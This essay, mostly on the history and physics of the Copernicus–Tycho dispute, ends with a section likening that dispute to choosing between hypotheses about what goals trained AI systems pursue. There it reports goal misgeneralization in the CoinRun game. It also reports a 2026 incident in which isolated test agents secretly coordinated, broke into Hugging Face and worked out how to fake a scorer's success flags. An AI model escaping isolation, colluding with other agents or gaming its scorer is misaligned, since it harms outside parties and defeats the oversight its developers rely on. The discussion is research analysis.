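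The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach attacked this argument in *The Science of Mechanics*, first published in German in 1883. Nobody can observe absolute space, he wrote, so nobody can say anything about motion in it. The water in the bucket is also turning relative to the stars, and an experimenter can observe only this relative motion. Mach added that nobody knew what would happen if the sides of the bucket were several leagues thick.

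Mach applied the same reasoning to the Earth. Its flattened shape, the weaker gravity at the equator and Foucault's pendulum show that it turns relative to the stars, but they prove absolute rotation only to someone who already believes in absolute space. He called the Ptolemaic and Copernican views "equally correct", although the Copernican one was "more simple and more practical".

*The Metaphysics of Machian Frame-Dragging* (Vassallo and Hoefer, 2019) distinguishes two readings of Mach. In the cautious reading, Mach only wanted physicists to describe motion relative to the stars instead of absolute space. In the radical reading, he wanted a new theory in which the matter of the universe causes inertia. The cautious reading barely affects Newton's case for a moving Earth, because the Earth still turns relative to the stars. Only the radical reading, which inspired Albert Einstein, could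 help Tycho's case.

### Einstein and Infeld on Ptolemy and Copernicus

Einstein and the physicist Leopold Infeld made the strongest claim that Sun-centred and Earth-centred descriptions are equally valid in *The Evolution of Physics* (1938). They wrote that classical physics favours Copernicus because a frame tied to the Sun is closer to an inertial frame than one tied to the Earth. But if physicists could write laws that hold in every frame, however it moves, the struggle between Ptolemy and Copernicus "would then be quite meaningless". "The sun is at rest and the earth moves" and "the sun moves and the earth is at rest" would be two conventions about two frames. They said that general relativity had provided such laws.

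They illustrated the idea with a conversation between two physicists, one of them on a spinning disc. The classical physicist argues that the disc must be turning because his colleague feels a push away from the centre. The colleague replies that the disc is at rest in "a strange gravitational field" that pushes everything outwards. A follower of Tycho could likewise say that the Earth is at rest in such a field.

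### Laws that hold in any coordinates

In general relativity, gravity is the curvature of spacetime. The theory describes this curvature with a metric, a rule that gives the separation between two neighbouring events. Einstein's equations keep the same form whatever smooth coordinates physicists use to label events, a property called general covariance.

Far from all masses, the metric in the coordinates of an inertial frame is

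d*s*² = −*c*² d*t*² + d*x*²

Here d*t* and d*x* are the differences in time and position between the two events, and d*s* is their separation. To put the Earth at rest, subtract its position from every other position, as in the change from Copernicus's system to Tycho's. If the Earth's velocity is *v* and the new positions are *X*, the same rule becomes

d*s*² = −(*c*² − *v*²) d*t*² + 2*v* · d*X* d*t* + d*X*²

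The physics is unchanged, but the metric has an extra term in the middle. Its relative size is *v* ÷ *c*, or about 0.0001, the ratio Bradley found from aberration. Its direction turns once a year, and it is as large a million light-years away as it is next to the Earth.

Using coordinates in which the Earth also doesn't rotate adds terms to the equations that grow with distance. A star at a distance *r* then circles the Earth at a speed of *w* × *r*, where *w* is the Earth's rate of rotation in radians per second. This exceeds the speed of light beyond 299,792 km/s ÷ 0.0000729 per second = 4.1 billion kilometres, or 27 AU, which is inside the orbit of Neptune. This is consistent with general relativity, because the speed limit applies to a body relative to the light passing it, and in these coordinates that light also circles the Earth.

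General covariance therefore lets physicists change the coordinates that describe an experiment without changing its result, but it is not a symmetry between states of motion. Smooth sailing and rest are related by such a symmetry, because experiments in the cabin of Galileo's ship cannot tell them apart, but the same experiments would reveal whether the ship was spinning. A physicist can describe the ring laser in Pisa with the Earth turning or at rest and calculate the same frequency either way. A ring that kept its direction relative to a gyroscope would give zero in both calculations.

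Einstein at first believed that general covariance would extend the principle of relativity from uniform motion to every kind of motion, according to *Genesis of general relativity* (2012). *Background Independence, Diffeomorphism Invariance, and the Meaning of Coordinates* (2015) denies that it does. Physicists can also rewrite Newton's theory to hold in any coordinates, and nobody thinks this makes it neutral between Copernicus and Tycho.

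### Why the equivalence principle works only nearby

Einstein's equivalence principle was a better argument than covariance. In a freely falling lift, a dropped watch and a dropped handkerchief both float, because they fall exactly as fast as the lift. The people inside can treat the lift as an inertial frame with no gravity, but Einstein and Infeld call it only a "pocket edition" of one. If the lift stretched from the North Pole to the equator, objects at its two ends would fall in different directions, and the people inside would notice.

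The Earth is in free fall around the Sun, so the Sun's pull disappears at the Earth's centre, just as the Earth's pull does in the lift. On the side facing the Sun, the pull is stronger than at the centre by about one part in 12,000, and this difference helps to raise the tides. At the Moon's distance, the difference can reach half a per cent. At Mars in opposition, the Sun's pull is less than half as strong as at the Earth. A freely falling frame at the Earth therefore works well for satellites but fails for the planets, whose motions Tycho and Copernicus disagreed about.

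Free fall removes one simple argument for a moving Earth. In *In Self-contradiction, Machian Geocentrism Entails Absolute Space*, Hartman and Nissim-Sabat (2014) argue against Mach that an accelerometer shows which of two bodies is accelerating, without reference to the stars. That is true of a tub of water pushed along a table. But the Earth and the Sun are both in free fall, so an accelerometer at the centre of either would read zero and could not single out one of them as the accelerated body.

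### What still singles out the barycentre

Some features of spacetime around the solar system are nevertheless the same in all coordinates. One is curvature, which shows up as tides. The Sun curves spacetime far more than the Earth does at the same distance, whichever body a physicist treats as at rest. The "strange gravitational field" on the spinning disc, by contrast, adds no curvature. This distinction is general relativity's counterpart to Newton's requirement that a real force must come from a body.

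Another is that spacetime becomes nearly flat far from the Sun and the planets. In some frames the metric approaches its simple form there, and in all of those frames the solar system's barycentre moves at a constant velocity and the Earth circles it once a year. In a frame that keeps the Earth at rest, the extra yearly term remains even at great distances.

Treating the solar system's surroundings as flat spacetime is an approximation, because the solar system lies inside the Galaxy. Soffel, Klioner and colleagues, in *The IAU 2000 resolutions for astrometry, celestial mechanics and metrology*, say that ignoring everything outside the solar system is, for some purposes, an "unphysical idealization". The barycentre accelerates towards the centre of the Galaxy, as Gaia's observations of quasars showed, but far less than the Earth accelerates towards the Sun. It is therefore a far better reference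 point than the Earth for describing the planets' motions, though it is not absolutely at rest.

### Thirring's rotating shell

To support Mach's radical idea, someone has to show that a rotating universe would make the water in a bucket at rest curve up at the sides. A change of coordinates is not enough. Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tried a simple version of this calculation in 1913, using an early form of general relativity. They calculated the effect inside a rotating hollow shell of matter, which stood in for the universe. Hans Thirring repeated the calculation with the finished theory in 1918, and according to *Solar system constraints on planetary Coriolis-type effects* (2010), his answer differed from Einstein's by a factor of two.

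Thirring found that the shell drags the inertial frames inside it around with it. A gyroscope there slowly turns, at a rate of

(4*GM* ÷ 3*c*²*R*) × the shell's rate of rotation

*G* is the gravitational constant, and *M* and *R* are the shell's mass and radius. For a shell with the mass and size of the Earth, the factor is about one part in a billion. So Mach was right that a thick enough bucket would have an effect, but walls several leagues thick are far too thin. *Spacetime, Spin and Gravity Probe B* (2015) reports that satellites have confirmed the related dragging outside the rotating Earth.

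Thirring's formula holds only for weak gravity. In 1966 Dieter Brill and Jeffrey Cohen studied a slowly turning shell of any mass. According to *Inertial Frame Dragging and Relative Rotation of ZAMOs* (2023), they found that as the shell approaches the size at which it would become a black hole, the inertial frames inside turn at the same rate as the shell, which physicists call perfect dragging. Someone inside such a shell would find that it does not turn relative to their gyroscopes, much as we find that the stars do not turn relative to ours.

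These calculations have limits that matter for Tycho. Thirring's shell produced the sideways and outward forces of a rotating frame, but also a force along the axis that a spinning bucket does not have. According to *Comments on Dragging Effects*, Herbert Pfister later showed that the shell gives the correct outward force only if it has a special shape and its parts turn at different rates. Vassallo and Hoefer stress the deeper problem that the shell rotates relative to empty, flat space at infinity. That space plays the same role as Newton's absolute space, so the calculations assume part of what Mach wanted to remove.

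Models of a closed universe avoid this because they have no infinity. In some of them, the total angular momentum must be zero and only relative rotation has meaning. If the real universe is like that, Mach was right that the Earth does not rotate relative to absolute space. But the Earth still rotates relative to gyroscopes and to the rest of the matter in the universe. Jupiter does too, more than twice as fast, and treating the Earth as stationary would be no better justified than treating Jupiter as stationary.

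### Popov's neo-Tychonic calculations

In 2013 the Croatian physicist Luka Popov tried to rescue Tycho's system by applying Mach's principle to the Earth's yearly motion. His title, *Newton-Machian analysis of Neo-tychonian model of planetary motions*, refers to a version of the system in which the distant stars share the Sun's yearly circuit. He worked with Newton's physics, not Einstein's. To every body of mass *m* he applied a force of

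*G* × *m* × (the Sun's mass) ÷ (the Sun's distance)²

The force always points from the Sun towards the Earth. He then calculated the paths of the Sun and Mars around a stationary Earth over seven years, and they matched the paths he got by subtracting the Earth's position from theirs in the Copernican system.

They were bound to match, because Popov's force produces the extra acceleration of Newton's Corollary VI. He took the size of the force from the Copernican orbit instead of calculating it from the masses and motions of the stars, and he assumed Mach's principle to conclude that the force was real. In a follow-up, *Dynamical description of Tychonian Universe*, he treated the daily rotation in the same way, choosing a formula that reproduced the known equations for a rotating frame.

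Hartman and Nissim-Sabat point out that this formula for the daily rotation does not depend on the amount or location of matter in the universe. It would be the same if half the galaxies were missing, so it cannot describe an effect of the galaxies. They also note that the yearly force does not depend on the Earth's mass, so the Sun would follow the same circle around a speck of dust, or around nothing. These objections refute Popov's claim to have explained the motions, but not his arithmetic.

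The two critics go too far when they say that observation has refuted every geocentric system. *On Mach's critique of Newton and Copernicus* (2003) cites stellar aberration, and their later paper adds the yearly change in the microwave radiation that fills the universe. These effects rule out a system in which only the Sun and the planets move, but not a full change to Earth-centred coordinates that also transforms the paths of light.

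### The reference systems astronomers use

Astronomers now use frames with the Earth at rest and frames with the Earth moving, often in the same calculation. In 2000 the International Astronomical Union defined two main systems for the accuracy that relativity requires:

- **The Barycentric Celestial Reference System** has its origin at the barycentre of the solar system. Astronomers use it for the orbits of the planets, the navigation of interplanetary spacecraft and the positions of stars.
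- **The Geocentric Celestial Reference System** has its origin at the Earth's centre. They use it for satellites and for the Earth's own rotation. Its axes do not turn with the Earth.

A third system rotates with the Earth and is used for positions on its surface. The three systems correspond to the old models. The Earth travels and spins in the barycentric system. It spins without travelling in the geocentric system, as in Longomontanus's model, and does neither in the system fixed to the ground, as in Tycho's.

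The choice of coordinate system is a matter of convenience. Soffel and colleagues give the example of the Moon, whose distance lasers measure to within a few centimetres. In barycentric coordinates, relativity squashes the Moon's orbit by about a metre because the Earth and the Moon are moving around the Sun. In coordinates that move with them, the largest such effect is only a few centimetres. For a distant star, barycentric coordinates are more convenient, and the resolutions define the star's coordinates only in that system. Parallax and aberration are then corrections used to convert the star's barycentric direction into the direction seen from the Earth.

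Even "not turning" needs a definition at this accuracy. The geocentric axes keep their direction relative to very distant objects, but a perfect gyroscope carried with the Earth would turn relative to those axes by 1.9 arcseconds a century, because the Sun curves spacetime. The two standards differ by only one part in 25 billion of the Earth's daily rotation, so the Earth rotates by either standard.

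### Which sentences depend on the frame

The old dispute mixed sentences that depend on the choice of frame with sentences that do not.

| Sentence | Does its truth depend on the frame? |
|---|---|
| The Sun is at rest. | Yes |
| The Earth is at rest. | Yes |
| The Earth turns relative to gyroscopes and the distant stars. | No |
| The Sun curves spacetime far more than the Earth does. | No |
| In any frame that is inertial far from the solar system, the Earth circles the barycentre once a year and the Sun stays close to it. | No, because it specifies the frame |

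Einstein and Infeld were right about the first two rows. But Tycho meant that the Earth is too heavy and sluggish to move and that the Sun really travels around it, not just that the Earth is at rest in a suitable set of coordinates. General relativity supports his claim no more than Newton's physics did.

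## Why a theory persuaded astronomers before direct observation did

By 1729, when Bradley announced aberration, few working astronomers still needed convincing that the Earth moves. Testimony from the 1670s and 1680s suggests that many had dropped Tycho's system before Newton's work of 1687, which is commonly credited with settling the matter. At that time they had neither a direct observation of the Earth's motion nor a correct theory of what moves the planets.

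### Who accepted a moving Earth, and when

Hooke claimed to have measured a parallax in a lecture given in 1670 and printed in 1674. In it he wrote that "the more knowing and judicious" had adopted the Copernican system. Vanin also quotes his complaint that tutors overawed the young into believing Ptolemy or Tycho. In 1682 Hooke went further, saying that "all the modern and best Astronomers" had accepted the Copernican system.

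Centore (1974), in *The Philosophy of Heliocentrism in Pre-Newtonian English Science*, quotes the second remark but says that in the earlier lecture Hooke placed himself in a select minority. The two remarks are compatible if heliocentrists were a minority of educated people and a majority of astronomers. Hooke was a partisan of heliocentrism, however, and may have counted only those who agreed with him among the best astronomers.

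Centore thinks a reasonable, educated person in England could still believe in a resting Earth around 1670. He names Isaac Barrow, Newton's predecessor in the Cambridge chair of mathematics, among those who rejected heliocentrism. Outside the Jesuit order, Vanin finds one follower of Tycho's own system in France, one in Denmark, one in Germany, two in the Netherlands and none in England, Italy, Spain or Poland. One of the Dutch followers, Johannes Luyts, published his textbook at Utrecht as late as 1692.

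Vanin's count excludes everyone who accepted the Earth's daily rotation. It also excludes Cassini, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as a follower of Tycho. Cassini is an important exception, but few other astronomers who were free to choose seem to have made the same choice.

Huygens's *Cosmotheoros*, printed in 1698, three years after his death, gives an account similar to Hooke's. He wrote that all astronomers accepted the Earth's motion by then, except those who were slow-witted or let human authority dictate their beliefs. Nobody surveyed astronomers, so "most astronomers by about 1680" is an estimate from scattered and partisan testimony.

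Universities changed more slowly and less evenly. Lutheran professors at Turku taught versions of Tycho's system until 1720, and Jesuit colleges could not teach a moving Earth as true. At Cambridge in the early eighteenth century, students still learned physics from a textbook by Jacques Rohault, a follower of Descartes, though Newton's friend Samuel Clarke had added Newtonian objections in the notes.

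### Descartes's vortices

Many of these early Copernicans got their physics from René Descartes. His *Principia Philosophiae* (*Principles of Philosophy*) of 1644 describes space as filled with fine matter that turns around the Sun in a whirlpool, or vortex, and carries the planets with it. A smaller vortex around the Earth carries the Moon. Descartes defined a body as moving only when it leaves the bodies touching it, so he could say that the Earth, resting in the fluid around it, did not move. This was prudent after Galileo's trial, but in Descartes's system the Earth still went around the Sun once a year.

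In *Cosmology and Physical Astronomy in Newton's General Scholium*, Smeenk explains that Descartes defended vortices by citing the clarity of their principles and the range of things they explained, from sunspots to new stars and the formation of planets. He made little attempt to calculate orbits. In his theory, neighbouring vortices press on one another, so he expected the orbits to change over time and had no reason to think Kepler's rules would continue to hold.

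Vortices are hard to combine with Tycho's system. In both systems the Earth is always about 1 AU from the Sun, between the distances of Venus and Mars. A fluid that carries Venus and Mars around the Sun would therefore flow past the Earth, and a follower of Tycho would have to explain why it carried every planet but not the Earth. This gave Cartesians a reason to prefer Copernicus decades before Newton published.

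Bernard de Fontenelle brought the vortex theory to general readers in his *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds* (1686), in which a philosopher teaches a marquise about both the moving Earth and the vortices. Astronomers used vortices more loosely. Thomas Streete, whose book Newton used to learn planetary astronomy, attributed the planets' motions to a vortex but based none of his calculations on it.

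Newton himself believed in vortices for years. In notes on comets written between 1681 and 1684, he still held that the heavens are a fluid revolving in the same direction as the planets, and he included a pull towards the Sun that weakens with the square of the distance. According to Smeenk, Newton had stopped believing in this fluid by the time he wrote *De motu* in 1684.

### How far Newton decided it

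The claim that Newton decided the dispute runs together changes of opinion that happened at different times.

| Change | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Most astronomers who were free to choose had dropped Tycho's system | About 1680 |
| Newton's argument from forces was in print | 1687 |
| Researchers in orbital mechanics had accepted universal gravity | 1750s to 1790s |

Many readers of the *Principia* were already Copernicans, so the book did not convert most of them to heliocentrism. It also did not quickly persuade them to accept Newton's theory of gravity. Its reviewer in the *Journal des Sçavans*, the Cartesian Pierre-Sylvain Régis, called the book the most perfect mechanics imaginable, but he thought Newton had written as a "mere Geometer" and had yet to supply a physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even in the first half of the eighteenth century an admirer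 could have given better evidence for the theory's promise than for its achievements. The theory's success in explaining how the planets depart from Kepler's orbits finally ended the opposition.

Huygens accepted Newton's conclusion that the Earth orbits the Sun but rejected a premise of the argument for it. When his copy of the *Principia* arrived, he wrote in his notebook that Newton had dismissed the Cartesian vortices and shown that gravitation towards the Sun holds the planets in their orbits. But he remained unpersuaded of mutual attraction, which Newton needed in order to show that the Sun barely moves.

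Theory persuaded most astronomers before direct observation did, but many of them were persuaded by a theory other than Newton's. Newton gave the best justification for a belief that many astronomers already held. He also made it much harder to return to Tycho's system, because a resting Earth now needed an extra force with no source. But a reader in 1730 who doubted universal gravity had better evidence that the Earth moves in Bradley's aberration than in the *Principia*.

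### Simplicity and coherence

Kuhn thought the Copernican system attracted its early followers through its harmony, since it did not predict planetary positions any better than Ptolemy's. The historian Owen Gingerich has argued more generally that a coherent picture of the world, not a proof, persuaded astronomers that the Earth moves.

Hooke's reasons for favoring the Copernican system in 1682 fit this account. He called it "the most simple", especially as Kepler had improved it, and cited the maxim that nature does nothing in vain. He did not appeal directly to the parallax he claimed to have found, and Centore suspects that he had lost some confidence in it. Even in his earlier lecture, Hooke admitted that if he had found no parallax, he would not have thought an almost infinite universe so absurd.

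Hooke's lecture also counts against this account. Aït-Touati, in *The Spirit of Invention*, points out that Hooke criticised harmony as insufficient for a scientific proof. He wanted an observation that would decide between Copernicus and Tycho, and he presented his parallax measurement as that observation. It seems that simplicity was enough to convince Hooke, but that he did not think it should be enough for his opponents.

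Whether the Copernican system was simpler than Tycho's depends on what "simple" means. Both systems use the same circles, so neither is simpler by that count. Kuhn noted that Tycho's universe is lopsided, because most of the planets' motions are not centred on its middle, but a lopsided arrangement could still be true. The Copernican system is clearly simpler only in explaining what moves the planets.

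The philosopher Mario Bunge said that astronomers adopted heliocentrism because it gave a truer picture of the facts, not because it was simpler. Centore rightly disputes this as history. Astronomers in 1682 could compare the two systems with the real solar system only through evidence, and most of their evidence fitted both.

### When a coincidence counts as evidence

Michel Janssen and Wayne Myrvold have tried to explain when a theory's coherence is evidence for it rather than a matter of taste. In 2002, Janssen drew attention to arguments that trace several striking coincidences to a common origin. In 2003, Myrvold expressed a related idea in terms of probability. On his account, a theory unifies two facts if assuming the theory makes one fact more informative about the other. He later argued that only this link adds support, so a common origin without it does not.

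The planets' backward loops are an example of such a link. Astronomers can work out the size of the Earth's orbit (or the Sun's, in Tycho's system) from the loops of either Mars or Jupiter, and the two results must agree. This counts against Ptolemy's system but doesn't help astronomers choose between Copernicus's and Tycho's.

The length of the year can distinguish heliocentrism from Tycho's system. Kepler noticed that in Tycho's system the planets' periods jump from 225 days for Venus to 687 for Mars. The period of 365 days belongs to the Sun, which orbits the Earth while the planets orbit the Sun. By Kepler's harmonic law, 365 days is the period a planet should have at the Earth's distance from the Sun.

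A calculation with Bayes's rule shows how much this match might be worth. It is only an illustration, and nobody in the seventeenth century reasoned this way. Suppose that in Tycho's system the Sun's period could have been anything between those of Venus and Mars, with equal chances for equal ratios (a logarithmic scale). The chance that it falls within 1 per cent of the harmonic law's value is

ln(1.01 ÷ 0.99) ÷ ln(687 ÷ 225) = 0.0200 ÷ 1.116 = 0.018

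If the Earth is at rest, the probability of the match is 1.8 per cent, or about 1 in 56. If the Earth is a planet that obeys the law, the match is practically certain, which makes it about 56 times as probable. Under Bayes's rule, we multiply the starting odds by this factor. Someone who first thought Tycho ten times as likely to be right as Copernicus should now think Copernicus about 5.6 times as likely to be right as Tycho.

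The factor depends heavily on the assumptions:

- **The range of periods.** Letting the Sun's period lie anywhere between Mercury's 88 days and Saturn's 10,759 lowers the chance of a match to 0.4 per cent, which makes the factor about 240.
- **An unknown link.** A follower of Tycho might give a 10 per cent chance to some undiscovered cause that makes the Sun obey the planets' law. The chance of a match then rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.018, or about 12 per cent, and the factor falls to about 9. Someone who started at ten to one for Tycho would still slightly prefer him.
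- **The order of discovery.** Kepler had the Earth's period in front of him when he looked for the law. This matters less than it might seem, because the other planets are enough to fix the law without the Earth.

The calculation also leaves out opponents who keep the whole Copernican theory but rewrite it with the Earth at rest. Their version predicts the same match, so the match is not evidence against it.

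Vanin thinks Kepler's harmonic law should have refuted Tycho's system. The law had turned out to hold for the moons of Jupiter, and later for the five moons then known around Saturn, so it was not peculiar to bodies orbiting the Sun. This was probably the best evidence available before 1687, but most astronomers do not seem to have made much of it. Smeenk says that astronomers widely accepted the law by the 1660s. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of the astronomers whose methods Newton knew, only Horrocks and Streete trusted it enough to calculate the planets' distances from their periods.

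### Turning the question into a measurement

Harper (2011), in *Isaac Newton's Scientific Method*, argues that Newton decided between an Earth-centred and a Sun-centred system by measuring the masses of the Sun and the planets. On Harper's account, a successful theory must predict the phenomena, and the phenomena must also give accurate measurements of the quantities that the theory uses to explain them.

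Each planet's period and distance from the Sun give a value for the strength of the Sun's pull, and this value is nearly the same for all five planets. If the Earth orbits the Sun, its orbit gives a sixth value that agrees with the others. If the Earth's gravity instead holds the Sun in orbit, the orbits of the Sun and the Moon give values for the strength of that gravity that differ by a factor of about 330,000.

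Guicciardini (2013), in *Essay Review of William L. Harper, Isaac Newton's Scientific Method*, agrees that matching measurements from different phenomena gave Newton's theory its strength, but objects that Harper's modern statistics make Newton look more precise than he was. To test the comparison between the Moon and a falling stone, for example, Harper calculates margins of error from four pendulum results and six estimates of the Moon's distance. Each source gave only a single preferred value, usually without the observations behind it, so nobody can tell how uncertain the values were.

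That objection does little to weaken the argument against Tycho, which does not depend on a precise figure. Even by Newton's least accurate estimate, the Sun was far more massive than the Earth.

The review of Harper's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a more serious problem. Newton's comparison of the Moon with a falling stone gives two measurements of one quantity only if a single force acts on both, which is what he was trying to show. He needed his rules of reasoning, which assign the same cause to the same kind of effect, to close this gap in the argument. A follower of Tycho could use the gap by denying that gravity moves the Sun. The mismatch of 330,000 would then prove nothing, although he would need to give another cause for the Sun's motion.

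Of these accounts, Harper's gives the best justification for accepting heliocentrism. But it cannot explain why Hooke said, five years before the *Principia*, that the best astronomers considered the question settled, or why Huygens agreed that the Earth moves without accepting mutual attraction.

### Which programme predicted new facts

Imre Lakatos and Elie Zahar offered a different explanation in the 1970s. They compared research programmes, meaning series of theories built around a common core, and held that scientists should prefer a programme that keeps predicting new facts. For Zahar, a fact can be new even if people have known it for centuries, as long as nobody designed the theory to fit it. The outer planets appear to move backward only at opposition. This counts as a new fact for Copernicus's theory because it follows from the Earth's motion without any special adjustment.

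They were mainly comparing Copernicus with Ptolemy. Tycho's system has the same consequence, but Tycho set out to reproduce the Copernican numbers with the Earth at rest, so by Zahar's standard he gets less credit for it. That standard makes the verdict depend on who came first. In about 1500, before Copernicus published anything, Nilakantha described all five planets circling the Sun, with the Earth at rest. The same planetary motions would then support a resting Earth in India and a moving Earth in Europe, which would be strange.

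The account works better for the period after Newton. The aberration of starlight was a new fact by any standard, and its size followed from the Earth's speed and the speed of light. Astronomers who kept the Earth at rest mostly borrowed improvements from the heliocentrists, as the Jesuits in Beijing did when they adopted Kepler's ellipses in 1742. This explains why astronomers did not return to Tycho's system, but most of the new facts came too late to explain why they had abandoned it.

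### How long the tie could last

In 1991 Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that two theories are observationally equivalent only relative to the knowledge of their time. To predict anything, astronomers have to combine a theory with other assumptions, such as those about light, forces or instruments. When these assumptions change, theories that once made the same predictions may make different ones.

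In 1588, when Tycho published his system, nobody knew the speed of light, so nobody could work out that the Earth's motion should shift the apparent positions of the stars by about 20 arcseconds. Better physics later removed objections to a moving Earth. According to Centore, Huygens showed around 1663 that the Earth would have to be many times larger before its daily spin could throw bodies off its surface.

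Laudan and Leplin's argument does not work against the full change of coordinates. Whatever physicists discover about light or gravity, they can rewrite the new law for an Earth at rest, and the two descriptions will still make the same predictions.

In 2008, John Norton noted that philosophers often prove two theories equivalent in a few pages, and suggested that when the proof is so easy, the two may be one theory in different words. The Copernican system and its full translation into Earth-centred coordinates seem to be such a pair. Tycho's own system seems to be a separate theory. Kuhn's proof, using the clockwork model, that it is equivalent to the Copernican system is just as short, but covers only the Sun, the Moon and the planets. Tycho also made claims about the stars and the heaviness of the Earth, which later astronomers could test.

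Kyle Stanford raised a different worry in 2006. Scientists choose the best theory they have thought of, but throughout history they have often failed to think of other good ones. Newton's readers compared his theory of gravity with vortices. None of them had conceived of general relativity, which eventually replaced Newton's theory, so they were wrong to treat his account as final. But Einstein's theory gave Tycho no more support than Newton's had, so Stanford's problem is much more serious for claims about what gravity is than for claims about which body orbits which.

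### The same argument for vortices

A sceptic can object that Descartes's vortex theory also unified many phenomena. Vortices explained why all the planets circle the Sun in the same direction and in nearly the same plane, and they connected the planets with sunspots and new stars. Newton's gravity explained none of this. According to Smeenk, Newton saw evidence of God's design in many of the features that Descartes had explained by vortices. Someone who only counted the phenomena each theory unified could reasonably have chosen vortices, as many good natural philosophers did for decades after 1687.

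Myrvold's standard partly explains why. Descartes gave many phenomena a common origin in vortices, but astronomers could not use the vortices to calculate one phenomenon from another. They could not use the period of Mars to predict anything about sunspots, or even to find the period of Jupiter. The harmonic law does let astronomers calculate Jupiter's period from its distance, and the result could have disagreed with the observed period.

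In Book 2 of the *Principia*, Newton calculated how a spinning sphere would drag a uniform fluid around with it, and the resulting vortex didn't match the motions of the planets. Their periods would increase with the square of their distance from the Sun, so Saturn, at 9.54 AU, would take 91 years to complete an orbit instead of 29½. A defender of vortices could correct the periods by letting the fluid's properties vary with distance, but Kepler had made the same kind of adjustment with the densities of the planets.

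Leibniz's vortex of 1689 was a better rival, because it gave elliptical orbits and an inverse-square pull. The fluid's speed around the Sun is inversely proportional to distance, which reproduces Kepler's area law. Mars's distance from the Sun ranges from 1.38 to 1.67 AU, so the fluid has to move 1.21 times as fast at the inner distance. But under Kepler's harmonic law, the speeds of two separate planets circling at those distances differ by a factor of only √1.21, or 1.10. A single fluid cannot have both speed ratios, so Leibniz needed a further assumption to get both of Kepler's laws.

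These replies show what was wrong with the vortices, but most of them were not available before 1687. Until then, a Cartesian who believed in a moving Earth held a true belief partly because of a false theory. So did Kepler, whose theory of a magnetic Sun was also wrong. Kepler's, Descartes's and Newton's theories were incompatible, but all three required the Earth to move. Their agreement is some evidence that it does, but weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because all three men were looking for a physics that would fit the Copernican system.

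## Whether a theory of training could decide between hypotheses about AI goals

AI researchers have a problem much like the one astronomers had in 1588, because several hypotheses about the systems they train fit everything they have observed. A modern AI system is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training changes these values step by step to improve a score, but nobody writes a goal into the network.

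Suppose a trained system behaves well in every test. It may be pursuing the goal its developers intended, or a proxy that happened to accompany that goal during training. It may want high scores for their own sake, or it may have some unrelated goal and behave well only to avoid retraining. All four hypotheses predict the same test results, but they can predict very different behaviour after release.

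### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example from a video game called CoinRun. The researchers trained an agent (an AI system that takes actions) by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The agent started at the left of each level and earned 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

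A success rate alone can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin will often hit it by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent.

The failure was easy to prevent. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the result. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

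"Get the coin" and "go right" are therefore like the Copernican system and Tycho's own version of his system. The two members of each pair predict the same results for some observations and different results for others, so a new observation can distinguish them.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) present a harder case in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied how a machine might infer what people want, but their mathematics applies to other agents too. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which represents what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions, including mistaken ones. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*).

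They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. A more troubling example reverses both parts:

*p*(*R*) = (−*p*)(−*R*)

Here −*R* is the opposite reward, and −*p* is a planner that always acts as *p* would if the reward were reversed. An agent that collects coins may want coins and plan well, or it may want to avoid coins and plan in exactly the wrong way. Moving the coin cannot show which description is correct, because both imply the same behavior in every possible level.

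Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual remedy of preferring the simplest explanation also fails, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Describing an agent as wanting nothing and just carrying out a fixed set of responses is simpler than any description people would find reasonable. They conclude that observers must add assumptions they cannot infer from behaviour.

This resembles the full change of coordinates, which no observation could rule out but which needs a force with no source. The theorem covers only evidence from behaviour, but AI developers also have the network's parameters and the record of its training.

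### What moved the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

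METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the "flags" that counted as proof of success. But they assumed the scorer would also read their records to check how they had obtained a flag, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. Many had also received tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, so legitimate solutions would have been little use to them.

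This is good evidence about the agents' immediate aim, but it doesn't establish their deeper goals. An agent that wants a passing score has a reason to study the scorer, and so does one that wants to help other agents. METR found both motives in the agents' written reasoning. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which seems to count against a purely selfish desire for a score. But some recruiters chose agents that already seemed certain to fail, so those agents had little to lose.

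METR could not question the main model involved, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse the training data in such cases. Investigators would need that access to find out which goals the training had favoured.

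### Kinematics, dynamics and direct observation

The astronomers' dispute suggests dividing the evidence into three kinds. This is only an analogy, but it helps show what each kind can do.

| Kind of evidence | Planetary systems | AI goals |
|---|---|---|
| Kinematics | Positions of the planets | Behaviour in training and tests |
| Dynamics | The forces each system requires | Which solutions training favours, and why |
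| Direct observation | Aberration and parallax | Readings of the network's internal states |

Much current work belongs in the first row. *From personas to intentions* argues that most methods for studying an AI system's "persona" describe how it normally behaves, but researchers need evidence that distinguishes between possible motives.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory for the second row is emerging, which they call "learning mechanics". They list the known rules for how a network's performance improves with its size alongside the laws of Kepler and Newton.

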